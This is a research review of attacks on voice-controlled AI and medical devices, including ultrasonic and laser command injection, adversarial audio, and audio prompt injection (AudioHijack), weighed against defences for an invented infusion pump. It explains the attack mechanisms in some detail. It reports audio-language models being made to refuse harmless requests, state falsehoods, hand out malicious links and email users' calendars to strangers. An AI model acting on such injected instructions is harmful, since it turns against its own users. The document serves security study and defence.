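# Adversarial robustness of AI medical devices and other safety-critical voice-controlled systems

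## How spoken commands and sensor readings can be manipulated

Adversarial robustness is the ability of an AI system to keep working correctly when someone deliberately alters its input. It matters most when the system's output is a physical action. In automated insulin delivery, an algorithm uses readings from a glucose sensor to set the dose that a pump delivers. A voice-controlled surgical instrument moves in response to sound. Anyone who can alter the readings or the sound may be able to change the dose or the movement without touching the machine.

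The problem is older than modern speech recognition. In its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces it to work from 1988 and to spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found an efficient way to compute harmful changes to a neural network's input. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner later did the same for speech, producing recordings that sounded almost like the originals but that the software transcribed as any text they chose.

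### From microphone to action

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a voltage. A converter then measures that voltage thousands of times a second, commonly 16,000 for speech, turning the command into a list of numbers. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023) describe the next steps for commercial assistants in *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks*. The assistant stays dormant until a wake word such as "Hey Siri" activates it, and some products also check who is speaking. A speech recogniser, a model that turns recorded speech into text or one of a fixed set of commands, estimates the most likely speech sounds and then the most likely words. Another program then works out what the speaker wants and starts the matching operation.

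An audio-language model is a language model that takes sound directly as input, so it skips some of these steps. In Qwen2-Audio, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, one network turns the sound into numerical features, and a language model generates a reply from them without needing a transcript. If other software lets the model call tools, the reply can delete a calendar entry or, in principle, set the speed of a motor.

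An attacker can interfere with this chain at nearly every link. The air in front of the microphone is the easiest to reach. Ultrasonic commands exploit the microphone's own electronics. Attackers can also imitate the wake word. Wang and colleagues found made-up phrases similar to the real wake word that woke every product they tried, though a human listener might well have mistaken those phrases for it too. Someone with access to the stored recording or the data connection can change the numbers directly, without playing any sound.

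*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 500 papers, describes how perception errors spread into reasoning, plans and physical actions. The motor controller at the end of this chain receives a number that does not indicate whether the person at the bedside actually spoke the command.

### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, often slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. Write x for the original recording, f for the model and f(x) for its output. The attacker looks for a change d such that

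f(x + d) = t, while the size of d stays below a limit ε.

Here t is the output the attacker wants, such as the text of a command that nobody spoke. The limit is meant to keep people from noticing the manipulation. Untargeted attacks, in which the attacker accepts any wrong output, are much easier to carry out.

For sound, the usual measure of size is the signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, in decibels:

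SNR = 10 × log₁₀(power of x ÷ power of d).

A higher signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) means a quieter change. At 30 decibels the change has a thousandth of the signal's power, at 20 decibels it has a hundredth, and at 0 decibels the two are equally powerful. SNR measures only relative power, and loud tones can mask quieter ones of nearby pitch, so two changes with the same SNR can differ a good deal in how easily people hear them.

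An attacker who has the model's parameters can find a suitable d by calculating, for each number in the recording, whether raising or lowering it slightly makes the output t more likely. The attacker adjusts all the numbers accordingly, trims any changes that exceed the limit, and repeats the process, often thousands of times.

### Why random noise of the same loudness fails

An attacker can change a model's output with a much smaller change to the input than random noise would need. A linear classifier, for example, multiplies each of n input numbers by a fixed weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero. Random noise pushes some terms up and others down, so its effects mostly cancel. An attacker who knows the weights can push every term in the same direction. For the same energy, this moves the total about √n times as far as typical random noise does. *Analysis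 of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, 2015) proved that the gap between robustness to random noise and robustness to adversarial changes grows in proportion to √n for linear classifiers. For one second of speech recorded as 16,000 measurements, √n is about 126, so random noise would need about 126 times the amplitude, or 42 decibels more, to move the total as far.

Speech recognisers are not linear, so this explanation is simplified and cannot replace measurement, but the measurements are consistent with it. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) measured the word error rate of Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number spoken. For the largest version, it was normally 1.6 percent. White noise as powerful as the speech raised it to 32.6 percent. A computed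 change 40 decibels below the speech, with a ten-thousandth of its power, raised it to 34.1 percent.

In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) held loudness constant instead. At 20 decibels, white noise changed the error rate of the speech recogniser Wav2Vec 2.0 by at most 0.2 percentage points from its usual 2 percent. Their computed change to the audio raised it to 35.6 percent in the most effective of twelve settings, although the attack used only the first second of each utterance and a language model's prediction of the words that followed. The attack was run on audio files and was untargeted, meaning that it caused transcription errors but did not plant a chosen command.

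Fitted noise has a smaller advantage over random noise when one sound has to work on many recordings. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, fitted a single noise signal to 100 clips and tested it on 2,000. The signal pushed Qwen2-Audio past a threshold for abnormal output on 63 percent of the 2,000 clips, compared with 17 percent for random noise of comparable magnitude. At a tenth of that amplitude, the figures were 15 and 6 percent.

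According to the theory in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023), a tester may need to try an exponentially large number of random changes to find one that fools a highly susceptible model. A manufacturer who tests a device with many hours of ward noise therefore learns how it handles that noise, but may not learn how vulnerable it is to deliberate attacks.

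### What the attacker knows and can reach

An attack's success rate means little without a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, can access and knows.

A white-box attacker knows the model's internal parameters, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. NIST acknowledges that white-box access is a very strong assumption but defends it as a way to test the worst case. The assumption is more realistic for a product built on an open model such as Whisper, whose parameters anyone can download. A black-box attacker has to estimate the useful direction by querying the model repeatedly, up to 30,000 times for one method that Wang and colleagues cite, or compute the change d on a different model and hope that it works on the target. Sometimes it does. The changes that Xie and colleagues computed for Wav2Vec 2.0 produced an error rate of up to 19 percent in the closely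 related HuBERT, but left a small version of Whisper within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal 4 percent.

How the altered audio reaches the model matters as much as what the attacker knows. With file input, the attacker feeds the altered audio directly to the model. In an over-the-air attack, a loudspeaker plays the sound and a microphone picks it up. Room echoes and distortion from both devices change the sound along the way, which can make the attack much less likely to succeed. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) includes an attack on voice identification that succeeded 98 percent of the time in digital simulation and 50 percent when played aloud.

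Attackers can design sounds to withstand the distortion from being played over the air, with mixed results. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, computed changes to audio that were designed to work across more than 700 simulated rooms. The best of them produced the exact target text in four plays out of ten, and was still audible as noise. Sadasivan and colleagues created sounds that made Qwen2-Audio output commands such as "Hey Qwen, send money to X" every time when given to the model as audio files. When played from a laptop and recorded on a phone, the sounds failed completely at first, but succeeded in ten trials out of ten once the search allowed for distortion. Those trials varied only the random seed of the model's output, so they are weak evidence about other rooms and microphones. The set-up also had no wake-word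 detector or payment system.

Commercial voice assistants have been harder to fool. In tests by Wang and colleagues, all ten adversarial recordings in one set fooled Google's and Microsoft's transcription services when submitted as files, but none worked when played to five commercial assistants. Another method, which alters the rhythm and intonation of speech, worked on Google Home four times out of ten. These are small samples from 2023, and assistants have changed a great deal since.

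A defence also needs a threat model. Sadasivan and colleagues found that compressing the recorded sound with a neural audio codec stopped their attack at every setting. But they had not designed the attack to survive compression, so the result doesn't show whether the codec would stop an adaptive attack, which is one redesigned by someone who knows which defence is in use. NIST notes that the field has a history of defences that did well against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones.

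### Prompt injection and false data injection

Two other kinds of manipulation don't require finely computed changes to the input. One is prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions hidden in material it receives as data. It works because the application joins trusted instructions and untrusted material into one input. For example, a letter that a model has to summarise might contain an instruction to do something else. The material can also be audio, as in AudioHijack, an attack on audio-language models.

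False data injection means replacing or altering the readings that a device receives while it is in use. If a dosing algorithm receives a glucose value of 250 when the true value is 100, it may calculate a dose that is correct for 250 but wrong for the patient. Neither the algorithm nor the attack has to involve machine learning. False data can enter at the sensor as well as through a data link. Li and colleagues, for example, list attacks that use sound to make motion sensors produce false readings.

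### Accidents, attacks and the two disciplines

Medical devices often fail without any attacker. In a notice about infusion pumps, which deliver fluids and medicines at a controlled rate, the US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA (2014), listed the problems that users reported most, including software errors, mistakes in use, alarm failures, and the delivery of too much or too little fluid. An attack might cause the same over-infusion as a worn part, but it calls for different reasoning about risk. Engineers can estimate how often a part fails, and they often rely on two independent failures being unlikely to coincide, but an attacker can cause both at once. An attacker can also compute an input that would occur by chance only once in a billion recordings, and then play it at will.

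Safety deals with accidents, and security deals with people who intend harm. Safety work starts from hazards, which are potential sources of harm such as an infusion running at the wrong rate. Young and Leveson, in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, point out that both professions exist to prevent losses but share few methods. Leveson (2020), in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, calls for methods that analyse the two together, and adds that neither is the same as reliability. For example, a pump that promptly and accurately carries out a forged command is reliable but not secure.

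### Laws, guidance and standards

Whether anyone has to test a device against attackers depends on whether the requirement appears in a law, a regulator's guidance or a technical standard. Laws, including regulations that agencies issue under statutes, bind those they cover, and authorities can enforce them. Guidance explains how a regulator interprets the law and what evidence it hopes to see. A company can usually meet the law some other way, but it should expect to explain its approach. A technical standard is a detailed specification agreed by experts in a standards body. Following one is voluntary until a law, regulator or customer requires or favours it. Under European Union law, for example, a manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement.

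NIST calls its catalogue of attacks "guidance", but explains in the preface that the advice is voluntary, has no legal force and is not guidance in the regulatory sense.

### An invented infusion pump

A hypothetical bedside infusion pump accepts spoken rate changes and has no internet connection. Its rollers squeeze a tube to move medicine from a bag into a patient's vein. FDA's *Assurance Case Report (guidance section 6)* mentions this mechanism among several for real pumps. A controller sets the motor speed to match a rate in millilitres per hour. A nurse can do everything using only the pump's screen and buttons.

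For voice control, the pump also has a microphone and a loudspeaker, and it runs a wake-word detector and a speech recogniser on the device itself. The recogniser turns speech into one of four commands: set the rate, pause, resume or confirm. It does not check who is speaking, because the staff change with every shift. When a nurse says the wake word and a new rate, the pump shows the number on the screen and plays it back aloud. The motor changes speed only after the spoken word "confirm".

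The invented pump has ordinary safeguards. The hospital's pharmacists maintain a drug library, which lists the permitted doses of each medicine, and a technician loads it from a USB stick. At least one real product allows this and checks the pump's settings against the hospital's limits, according to a device summary that Innolitics republishes. The invented pump has two limits for each medicine. If the prescription is 5 millilitres per hour, for example, a setting above 10 triggers an alert that a nurse can override by pressing a button, and the pump rejects any setting above 20. FDA suggests that hospitals consider hard limits, like this second one, for high-risk medicines.

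The invented pump also detects air in the line, sounds an alarm when the tube is blocked and prevents fluid from running freely into the patient under gravity. American Nurse, a nursing journal, advises hospitals to choose pumps with these three features. The pump logs every rate change, with the time and whether the command came by voice or by button.

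## Commands sent to microphones by ultrasound and light

A microphone's electronics respond to ultrasound and light as well as to audible sound, so an attacker can use either to send a command that nobody spoke. The speech recogniser receives what looks like an ordinary command and transcribes it correctly. Training a better model therefore doesn't help, and it may even make the attack easier, because a better recogniser can transcribe fainter and more distorted speech.

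### How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

Ultrasound is sound above about 20 kilohertz, or 20,000 vibrations a second, which is roughly where human hearing stops. Speech recognition has no use for it, so devices contain a low-pass filter, a circuit that removes high frequencies before the converter turns the voltage into numbers. This would keep ultrasound out if the microphone's output were exactly proportional to the incoming sound. It isn't. Microphones and their amplifiers add a small term that depends on the square of the input. If s(t) is the sound at time t, then

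output = A × s(t) + B × s(t)²,

where B is much smaller than A.

Now suppose that an attacker plays a steady ultrasonic tone, called a carrier, and makes its strength rise and fall with a recorded voice command m(t). Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, worked out what the microphone records. With ω for the carrier's frequency, the algebra takes three lines:

s(t) = (1 + m(t)) × cos(ωt)

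s(t)² = ½(1 + m(t))² + ½(1 + m(t))² × cos(2ωt)

after the low-pass filter: ½B × (1 + 2m(t) + m(t)²)

The first line contains only ultrasound, so people nearby hear nothing. The second line follows from the identity cos²x = ½ + ½cos 2x. The filter then removes the carrier and everything around twice its frequency. That leaves the command m(t), a weak distortion m(t)², and a constant, which makes no sound.

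The copy of the command forms before the low-pass filter and occupies the same frequencies as real speech, so filtering it out of the recording would remove the nurse's voice too. The low-pass filter has also removed the carrier, which was the best evidence of an attack. Roy and colleagues considered solving the last line for a voice signal that would explain the recording, then checking whether that signal produced the same words. It always would, because it is only a cleaner version of the same speech. The only remaining trace of the attack is the distortion m(t)².

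### DolphinAttack and the problem of range

The best-known demonstration is *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), which tested inaudible commands on 16 device models and seven speech recognition systems. Nearly all of them responded, at maximum distances ranging from 2 to 175 centimetres. An Amazon Echo smart speaker accepted commands from 165 centimetres, but the navigation system of an Audi accepted them from only 10. The iPhone 6 Plus could be activated from 2 centimetres but never recognised a full command, so the weakness depends heavily on the particular microphone and circuit. An Apple Watch carried out the command "turn on airplane mode" every time with office noise in the background, 80 percent of the time with café noise and 30 percent with street noise.

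In a separate paper also called *Inaudible Voice Commands*, Song and Mittal (2017) reported 100 percent success against an Android phone at 3 metres and 80 percent against an Echo at 2 metres. Roy and colleagues describe that attack as partly audible. This is because loudspeakers have a squared term too, so when an attacker turns up the power to reach further, the loudspeaker itself starts to produce an audible copy of the command.

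Roy and colleagues got around this by splitting the voice signal across many small loudspeakers, so that the sound leaking from them was too quiet to hear. Their signal activated an Echo half the time at 24 feet (about 7 metres) and worked from somewhat further away on phones. Closed doors and windows stopped it. *Sirens' Whisper* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used the same effect with ordinary loudspeakers to pass hidden prompts to language models that accept speech.

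### Light Commands

Light travels further than ultrasound and passes through glass. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) aimed a laser at a microphone and varied the beam's brightness in step with a recorded command. The microphone produced an electrical signal as if it had picked up the command as sound. Its output follows the brightness directly, so the attack doesn't need a squared term.

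To find out why microphones respond to light, researchers opened one and lit its parts one at a time. Light on the chip produced a current that the circuit processed as a signal from the diaphragm, the thin membrane that normally moves with the sound. Covering the chip with opaque epoxy stopped this current. Light on the diaphragm still produced a signal, probably by making it vibrate slightly.

All seventeen products they tested accepted commands this way, including smart speakers, phones, a tablet and a thermostat. They counted a success only when a device recognised every test command three times in a row. Two smart speakers still met this criterion at 110 metres, the length of the corridor, but phones did so only at 5 to 10 metres. These distances assume good aim at a stationary microphone that faces the beam, so the outdoor test is perhaps more informative. The team sent commands from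 a bell tower to a Google Home on an office windowsill 75 metres away, through closed double glazing.

Sugawara and colleagues informed the manufacturers before publishing. They also kept in contact with the FDA, whose rules affect whether a device maker must treat a microphone as an attack route.

### Ultrasound through a table top

A laser needs a clear view of the microphone, and ultrasound in air needs a fairly open path. *SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids both requirements by sending ultrasound through the table under a phone. A small transmitter beneath the table makes the tabletop vibrate, the vibration passes into the air next to the phone, and the microphone picks it up as a voice command.

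Solids distort speech. In a board, higher frequencies travel faster than lower ones, so the parts of a word arrive at slightly different times. To compensate, SUAD estimates the distance to the phone from the sound the phone makes when someone puts it down, then uses a trained model to distort the command in the opposite way before sending it.

Across six smartphones, from a Samsung Galaxy S6 to a Galaxy S24, SUAD had a median success rate above 89.8 percent for waking the assistant and above 82.8 percent for getting it to carry out a command. In the same comparison, the success rate of SurfingAttack, an earlier attack through tables, did not exceed 74 percent for waking the assistant. At least half of SUAD's commands still worked at distances of 113 to 158 centimetres, depending on the material. Thicker boards reduced its success rate, which fell from 84 percent through 10 millimetres of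 wood to about 33 percent through 20 millimetres with the stronger of two signals.

The attack worked well, but it requires the attacker to have already been in the room, hidden a transmitter and recorded the victim's voice. The training data included the same kinds of table as the tests, so the attack might work less well on an unfamiliar surface.

### How well the practical objections stand up

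SUAD partly answers the objection that an attacker needs a clear line of sight. When Liu and colleagues put objects on the table between the attacker and the phone, DolphinAttack's success fell as the objects got larger, while SUAD's barely changed. But SUAD requires access to the table. Lasers, similarly, partly answer the objection that an attacker must be nearby. A laser can work from another building, but only if the microphone is visible from there and stays still long enough for someone to aim.

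Speaker verification, in which a device checks who is speaking, was a weak barrier. Smart speakers in 2020 would unlock a door for an unfamiliar voice. Phones did check the voice, but Sugawara and colleagues found that Apple's and Google's assistants checked only the wake word, so the rest of the command could be in anyone's voice. The team needed no recording of the owner for the wake word, because each of the four phones and tablets they tried accepted at least one of 18 off-the-shelf synthetic voices. Manufacturers may have tightened the check since then, but SUAD's commands, which imitate the owner's voice from about five seconds of recorded speech, achieved the success rates above on phones as recent as 2024.

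The device's reply is harder to hide than the command. Assistants usually answer aloud and light up, which should alert anyone in the room. An attacker can first tell the device to lower its volume, and some of the products that Sugawara and colleagues tested went completely silent. The researchers found no way to hide the indicator lights, which they acknowledge as a limitation of any attack that injects commands, but the lights matter only if someone is looking at the device.

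Adversarial recordings did poorly against the commercial assistants that Wang and colleagues tested, but that result offers little reassurance here. Those recordings attack the model, and an assistant that is good at ignoring strange noises may still carry out a clear command sent by ultrasound or light.

### Detecting the attack or keeping it out

Some defences look for traces that an attack leaves in the recording. Part of the distortion m(t)² falls below 50 hertz, where human voices have almost no energy. Fans and air conditioners also produce plenty of sound there, so Roy and colleagues checked whether the low-frequency energy rose and fell with the speech at higher frequencies. Their detector, LipRead, combines this check with two other features. It caught 98 percent of attacks, and 97 percent of its alarms were correct. They tried to defeat it by adding noise, without much success,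 but they don't prove that nobody else could. Zhang and colleagues had earlier reported perfect detection, but on only 14 test recordings. For lasers, *Protecting Voice-Controlled Devices against LASER Injection Attacks* (2023) proposes a detector based on the traces that a beam leaves in the microphone signal.

It is unclear how well such detectors work across different devices. In *METAGUARDIAN*, Ning, Wang and Tang (2025) recorded the same inaudible command on several phones and computed LipRead's three features. One feature differed by 81 percent between devices, and the attack would have passed as legitimate on three phones. Ning and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, but a manufacturer could easily repeat this check on its own hardware.

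Changing the hardware is a more direct approach. Roy and colleagues point out that a second microphone, built to pick up ultrasound, would reveal the carrier. An opaque barrier in front of the diaphragm would block a straight beam of light, while sound would bend around it. Devices with several microphones can also compare their signals, since a narrow laser beam reaches only one microphone while a voice reaches them all. A wider beam could defeat that comparison by lighting every microphone. Sugawara and colleagues have used a beam that covered a whole smart speaker from 10 metres, although they did not test it against such a defence.

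SUAD also includes a defence, in which the phone continuously plays a quiet ultrasonic signal. An attack signal mixes with it in the microphone, so the squared term produces a garbled command instead of a clean one. Ordinary speech has no carrier for the signal to mix with, so it is unaffected. The defence blocked more than 98 percent of commands from SUAD, SurfingAttack and DolphinAttack. Liu and colleagues varied the timing and frequency of the attacks, but they did not report testing the defence against an adaptive attacker.

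MetaGuardian is a small piece of 3D-printed resin that fits over the microphone and needs no power or software. Tiny cavities inside it resonate with ultrasound and absorb it, a side channel lets speech through, and the opaque walls block light. A coiled passage also distorts the frequencies in which attackers tend to hide the changes in adversarial examples.

Ning and colleagues tested the defence on five phones and four smart speakers. It stopped every attempt by three known ultrasonic attacks at their normal working distances, and more than 93 percent at half a metre, where the signal is stronger. In a test with 20 volunteers, the devices still recognised every genuine command. For lasers, the team found that the resin blocked all the light, but they did not try to inject a command.

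Most of these tests took place under controlled conditions. Ning and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who hops between frequencies could get past the fixed filter, and that electromagnetic interference can put a signal into the circuit without passing through the resin. The filter is also bulky and may disable features that rely on ultrasound, such as gesture recognition.

Liveness detection tries to verify that a living person is speaking. Wang and colleagues explain that loudspeakers and human vocal tracts leave different acoustic patterns, which a device with several microphones can pick up. Other systems use radar to detect throat movement, or a microphone worn against the throat. A device can also ask a simple random question before it acts. This works well against an attacker using a laser from a distance, who probably can't hear the question, but an attacker sitting two metres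 away can hear it.

### Which objections would hold at a hospital bedside

None of these experiments involved a voice-controlled medical device, so this part is reasoning rather than a finding. The example is the invented infusion pump, which waits for a spoken "confirm".

The need to be close to a pump would offer little protection, because visitors and other patients sit within a metre or two of one for hours. Ward noise would spoil some attempts, but wards are quieter at night and an attacker can try again. The need for line of sight is a better barrier against lasers, because closing a blind or turning the pump away from the window is enough to block them. It is unknown whether ultrasound could carry a usable command through a bed frame or a metal pole, because Liu and colleagues tested only flat boards.

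Adding speaker verification to the pump would require enrolling every nurse on every shift, and a cloned voice might still pass. The spoken "confirm" adds almost no protection, because an attacker who can send a command can also send the confirmation.

The read-back offers more protection. The attacker can't silence it because none of the pump's four voice commands changes the volume. An alert patient or a nurse within earshot might well object on hearing a new rate, but a sedated patient alone in a room would not.

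The most reliable safeguard is the button press that the pump requires before it exceeds the lower of its two dose limits, although this requirement exists for another reason. Neither ultrasound nor light can press a button, so in the earlier example a forged command could double the prescribed rate but not raise it further. It could also reduce the rate or pause the infusion, which the upper limits don't prevent and which is just as dangerous for some medicines. Requiring a button press for every "confirm" would stop forged commands from making any of these changes, but it would make voice control less convenient.

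A filter like MetaGuardian would help, but probably not enough by itself. If 7 percent of commands got through at half a metre and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have about an even chance of getting at least one command through. Hospital staff would also have to disinfect the filter, which is full of narrow channels.

Attackers can also target sensors other than microphones. Sugawara and colleagues cite a 2016 attack that used light to mislead the optical sensor that counts drops in an infusion pump, and a confirm button would not prevent such an attack.

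## Hidden instructions in audio given to language models

An attacker can also hide a command in audible sound. People in the room notice only a hiss, some music or a colleague's voice, while the model acts on words that nobody said. A better microphone does not prevent this kind of attack because it exploits the model, rather than the microphone as ultrasound and laser attacks do.

### Early attacks on speech recognisers

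A speech recogniser reduces sound to a fairly small set of features and discards the rest, including much that people rely on to follow speech. In *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), Carlini, Mishra and colleagues distorted spoken commands to keep those features and remove as much else as possible. Two phones running Google's recogniser correctly identified 60 percent of the distorted commands, compared with 85 percent of the originals. Paid online workers understood 41 percent of the distorted commands, compared with 81 percent of the originals.

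Results varied widely between commands. The phones recognised the distorted "OK Google" 95 percent of the time, while people understood it only 22 percent. But people understood the distorted "call 911" slightly more often than the undistorted version. The researchers had judged the distorted version unintelligible before the test, which suggests that someone who already knows the words is a poor judge of how well they are hidden.

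The team also attacked CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser whose parameters they knew. The resulting commands sounded like noise, and only one of 377 human transcriptions captured the meaning. Sphinx recognised them as audio files but could not transcribe them when they were played aloud, partly because the computed signal contained spikes too sharp for a loudspeaker's membrane to reproduce. To fix this, Carlini and colleagues had to play and record the sound repeatedly while computing it, which took 32 hours for a single command. Sphinx then recognised that command in 82 of 100 plays, at half a metre in a quiet room. The attacker has to do this only once, but the sound is fitted to one particular loudspeaker.

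Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Audio Adversarial Examples* that an attacker could alter an ordinary recording instead of producing noise. They took 100 recordings, chose ten false transcriptions for each, and made Mozilla's DeepSpeech speech recogniser produce the exact false text every time. On average, the added sound peaked 31 decibels below the original recording's peak, roughly the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room.

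Adversarial audio can cause a speech recognition system to transcribe music as speech, or to miss speech entirely. In a voice-controlled device, a lost command can be as harmful as a forged one. If an infusion pump never registers the word "pause", it keeps running, and no confirmation step would catch the error.

Carlini and Wagner knew the model's parameters and fed their files directly into it, so their perfect success rate doesn't show whether the attack works through a loudspeaker. In 2026, Protopopov obtained an exact phrase in four out of ten plays, which suggests that attacking through a loudspeaker is still difficult.

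### How AudioHijack takes over a reply

An attack on a speech recogniser makes it produce the wrong text, but a recording given to an audio-language model can also contain a prompt injection. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) exploited this with an attack they call AudioHijack, described in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*.

Most earlier attacks on these models were jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get the model to produce forbidden material. In AudioHijack, the user is the victim. Someone might ask an assistant to summarise an online meeting without knowing that one participant has altered their audio. The attacker controls only that audio and can't see or change what the user types or says, but does have the parameters of the model or a closely related one.

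The altered audio makes the model begin its reply with words the attacker chose. A language model generates each word from everything that precedes it, including its own reply so far. If the reply begins with an agreement to send an email, for example, the model tends to go on to produce the command that sends it.

The attacker has to alter the audio without knowing what the user will ask. For each word it generates, a language model gives every earlier piece of its input a numerical weight, called attention, which determines how much that piece affects the result. When Chen and colleagues compared successful and failed attacks, they found that in the failed ones most of the weight had gone to the user's request instead of the audio. They therefore computed the change against many sample requests at once, and added a term to the calculation that favoured changes drawing more attention to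 the audio.

Both steps helped, but computing the audio changes for many requests helped much more than adding the attention term. On one model, changes computed for a single request succeeded 18 to 65 percent of the time when the user asked something else, while changes computed for many requests succeeded more than 77 percent of the time. Adding the attention term raised the latter by at most 14 percentage points.

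### The disguise as reverberation

Adding a computed signal to a recording tends to leave an electronic hiss. Chen and colleagues avoided this by reshaping the recording with very short computed echoes and penalising echoes that differed too much from those of a real room. The result should sound like the same recording made in a slightly more echoing place. The change is hardest to hear in music, because music usually contains some reverberation already.

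For speech, the echo method had a signal-to-noise ratio of about 29 decibels, compared with 22 for the better of two methods that add a signal. This comparison favors the echo method because its reference recording already had natural reverberation added, so the figure leaves out the most audible part of the change. The evidence also comes from computed measures of sound quality rather than a test with listeners. Few people may notice a little extra echo in a stranger's recording, but someone who knew the original might.

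Listeners can hear an AudioHijack recording, but the alteration to it is hard to notice. Some press coverage, such as Christian's *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos*, called the sounds inaudible, which better describes ultrasound.

### Results on thirteen models

Chen and colleagues used altered recordings to attack 13 audio-language models. They tried to cause six kinds of misbehaviour: claiming to be unable to hear the audio, refusing a harmless request, stating a falsehood, giving the user a malicious link, taking on a different persona and misusing a software tool. They tested each recording with 100 requests they had not used to prepare it. The average success rate ranged from 79 to 96 percent, depending on the kind of misbehaviour.

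SpeechGPT resisted attack much better than the other models, misbehaving as the attacker intended in only 15 to 42 percent of trials. It converts sound into codes from a list of 1,000, while two models of similar design use more than 16,000. Chen and colleagues think the short list leaves an attacker less room for fine adjustments. If so, the protection has a drawback, because coarser codes also preserve less of what a genuine speaker said.

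Only three of the models could use tools, which in this experiment meant searching the web, downloading a file, listing calendar entries and sending email. In the hardest test, the model had to read the user's calendar and then email it to a stranger. The attack worked 95 percent of the time on Ultravox and 83 percent on Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal, but only 59 percent on Voxtral Mini, from the French company Mistral. Voxtral Mini often asked the user to confirm before it sent the email.

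Longer recordings also weakened the attack. Altering 15 seconds of a one-minute recording made the smallest model report silence in 97 percent of attempts. Altering 15 seconds of a ten-minute recording worked 58 percent of the time, and altering 30 seconds raised that to 89 percent. An attacker can therefore largely offset the effect of a longer recording by altering more of it.

### Three commercial agents

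The team then sent altered recordings to three commercial agents, one from Microsoft and two from Mistral. Results were lower and much less even.

| What the altered audio made the agent do | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral Mini | Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say that it could not hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuse a harmless request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| State a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
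| Give the user a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Take on a different persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuse a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

Attacks that tried to make the model misuse tools succeeded 41 to 65 percent of the time, which is the most relevant result for a device that acts on the world. Attacks that tried to make the model give out a malicious link succeeded least often on Voxtral Small, probably because the model has to reproduce the address exactly.

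The team sent only recordings that had already worked on a model running on its own computers, so these percentages measure how often successful attacks carry over to the agents, not how often a new attempt would succeed. The team had computed the recordings for the first two agents on openly available versions of the same models. Voxtral Small shares its audio-processing part with Voxtral Mini but has a different language model, and attacks on it succeeded less often in nearly every row.

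Chen and colleagues reported the problem to Microsoft and Mistral. They acknowledge that the attack requires the parameters of the target model or a closely related one, that it transfers poorly between model families, and that they did not test it on any complete device, such as a phone or a smart speaker.

### Whether the attacks work through the air

Chen and colleagues do not report playing any of their sounds through a loudspeaker. They gave files to the models on their own machines and sent files to the commercial agents over the internet. This is realistic for an uploaded recording or an online video, which reaches the model as data. It does not show whether the attack would work on a device that listens to a room, because the room would add its own echoes to the ones the attacker computed.

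The study of Qwen2-Audio by Sadasivan and colleagues fills part of this gap. Their sounds worked through the air only after the search allowed for distortion. The attack failed when the team prepared the sounds only for background noise and shifts in time. It began to work when they also made the sounds withstand the random loss of some frequencies. Leaving background noise out of the search lowered success from 100 to 70 percent.

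Sadasivan and colleagues' attack on Qwen2-Audio worked when played across a room, but the model received only the attacker's sound, with no user request. AudioHijack works alongside user requests that the attacker does not know in advance, but it has not been shown to work across a room. Neither result shows that an attack played across a room can succeed when the model also receives an unknown user request.

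*Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a third party who plays instructions while the user is speaking and has no knowledge of the model's internals. The attacks used ten methods to keep the user from understanding the instructions. Some relied on ultrasound, some made speech resemble background noise, and others used a dialect, a foreign language or a different speed. The instructions also imitated the wording of a system message so that the model would take them for a new task.

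Liu and colleagues tested 11 agents, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed the injected instruction 69 percent of the time on average. The tests ran in a simulated environment where tool calls had no real effect, and the researchers warn that the figure doesn't prove a deployed product would carry out the same action. They also tried selected attacks on a commercial product, the Doubao AI Smartphone, with human volunteers nearby. Some attacks still worked at various distances and angles, and the volunteers had trouble noticing or understanding some of the instructions. The researchers describe these physical tests as evidence about particular cases, which seems right.

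### Instructions in plain speech

Some models can be misled even when the inserted audio is not concealed. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, Hou, He and colleagues (2025) compared five models using ordinary synthetic speech and everyday noises. In one test, the user typed a question about a recording into which somebody had inserted a different spoken question. A robust model would answer the typed question.

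OpenAI's GPT-4o-audio-preview did so only 3 percent of the time and Qwen2-Audio 10 percent. The rate was 48 percent for Salmonn, 92 percent for Qwen-omni-turbo and 94 percent for Phi-4-Multimodal. The inserted questions were harmless and on the same subject as the recording, so answering them is a fairly mild failure. An assistant that answers a spoken question is often doing what its user wants. The test measures whether a model can tell whose question to answer, which is necessary but not sufficient for security.

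Other tests produced quite different rankings, and no model did well on every test. Prejudiced remarks inserted into a recording led some other models to biased answers but barely affected GPT-4o-audio-preview. Everyday noises misled all five models. For example, a model placed a conversation about the time and a meeting in an office, but chose a bathroom when the sound of a flushing toilet was added.

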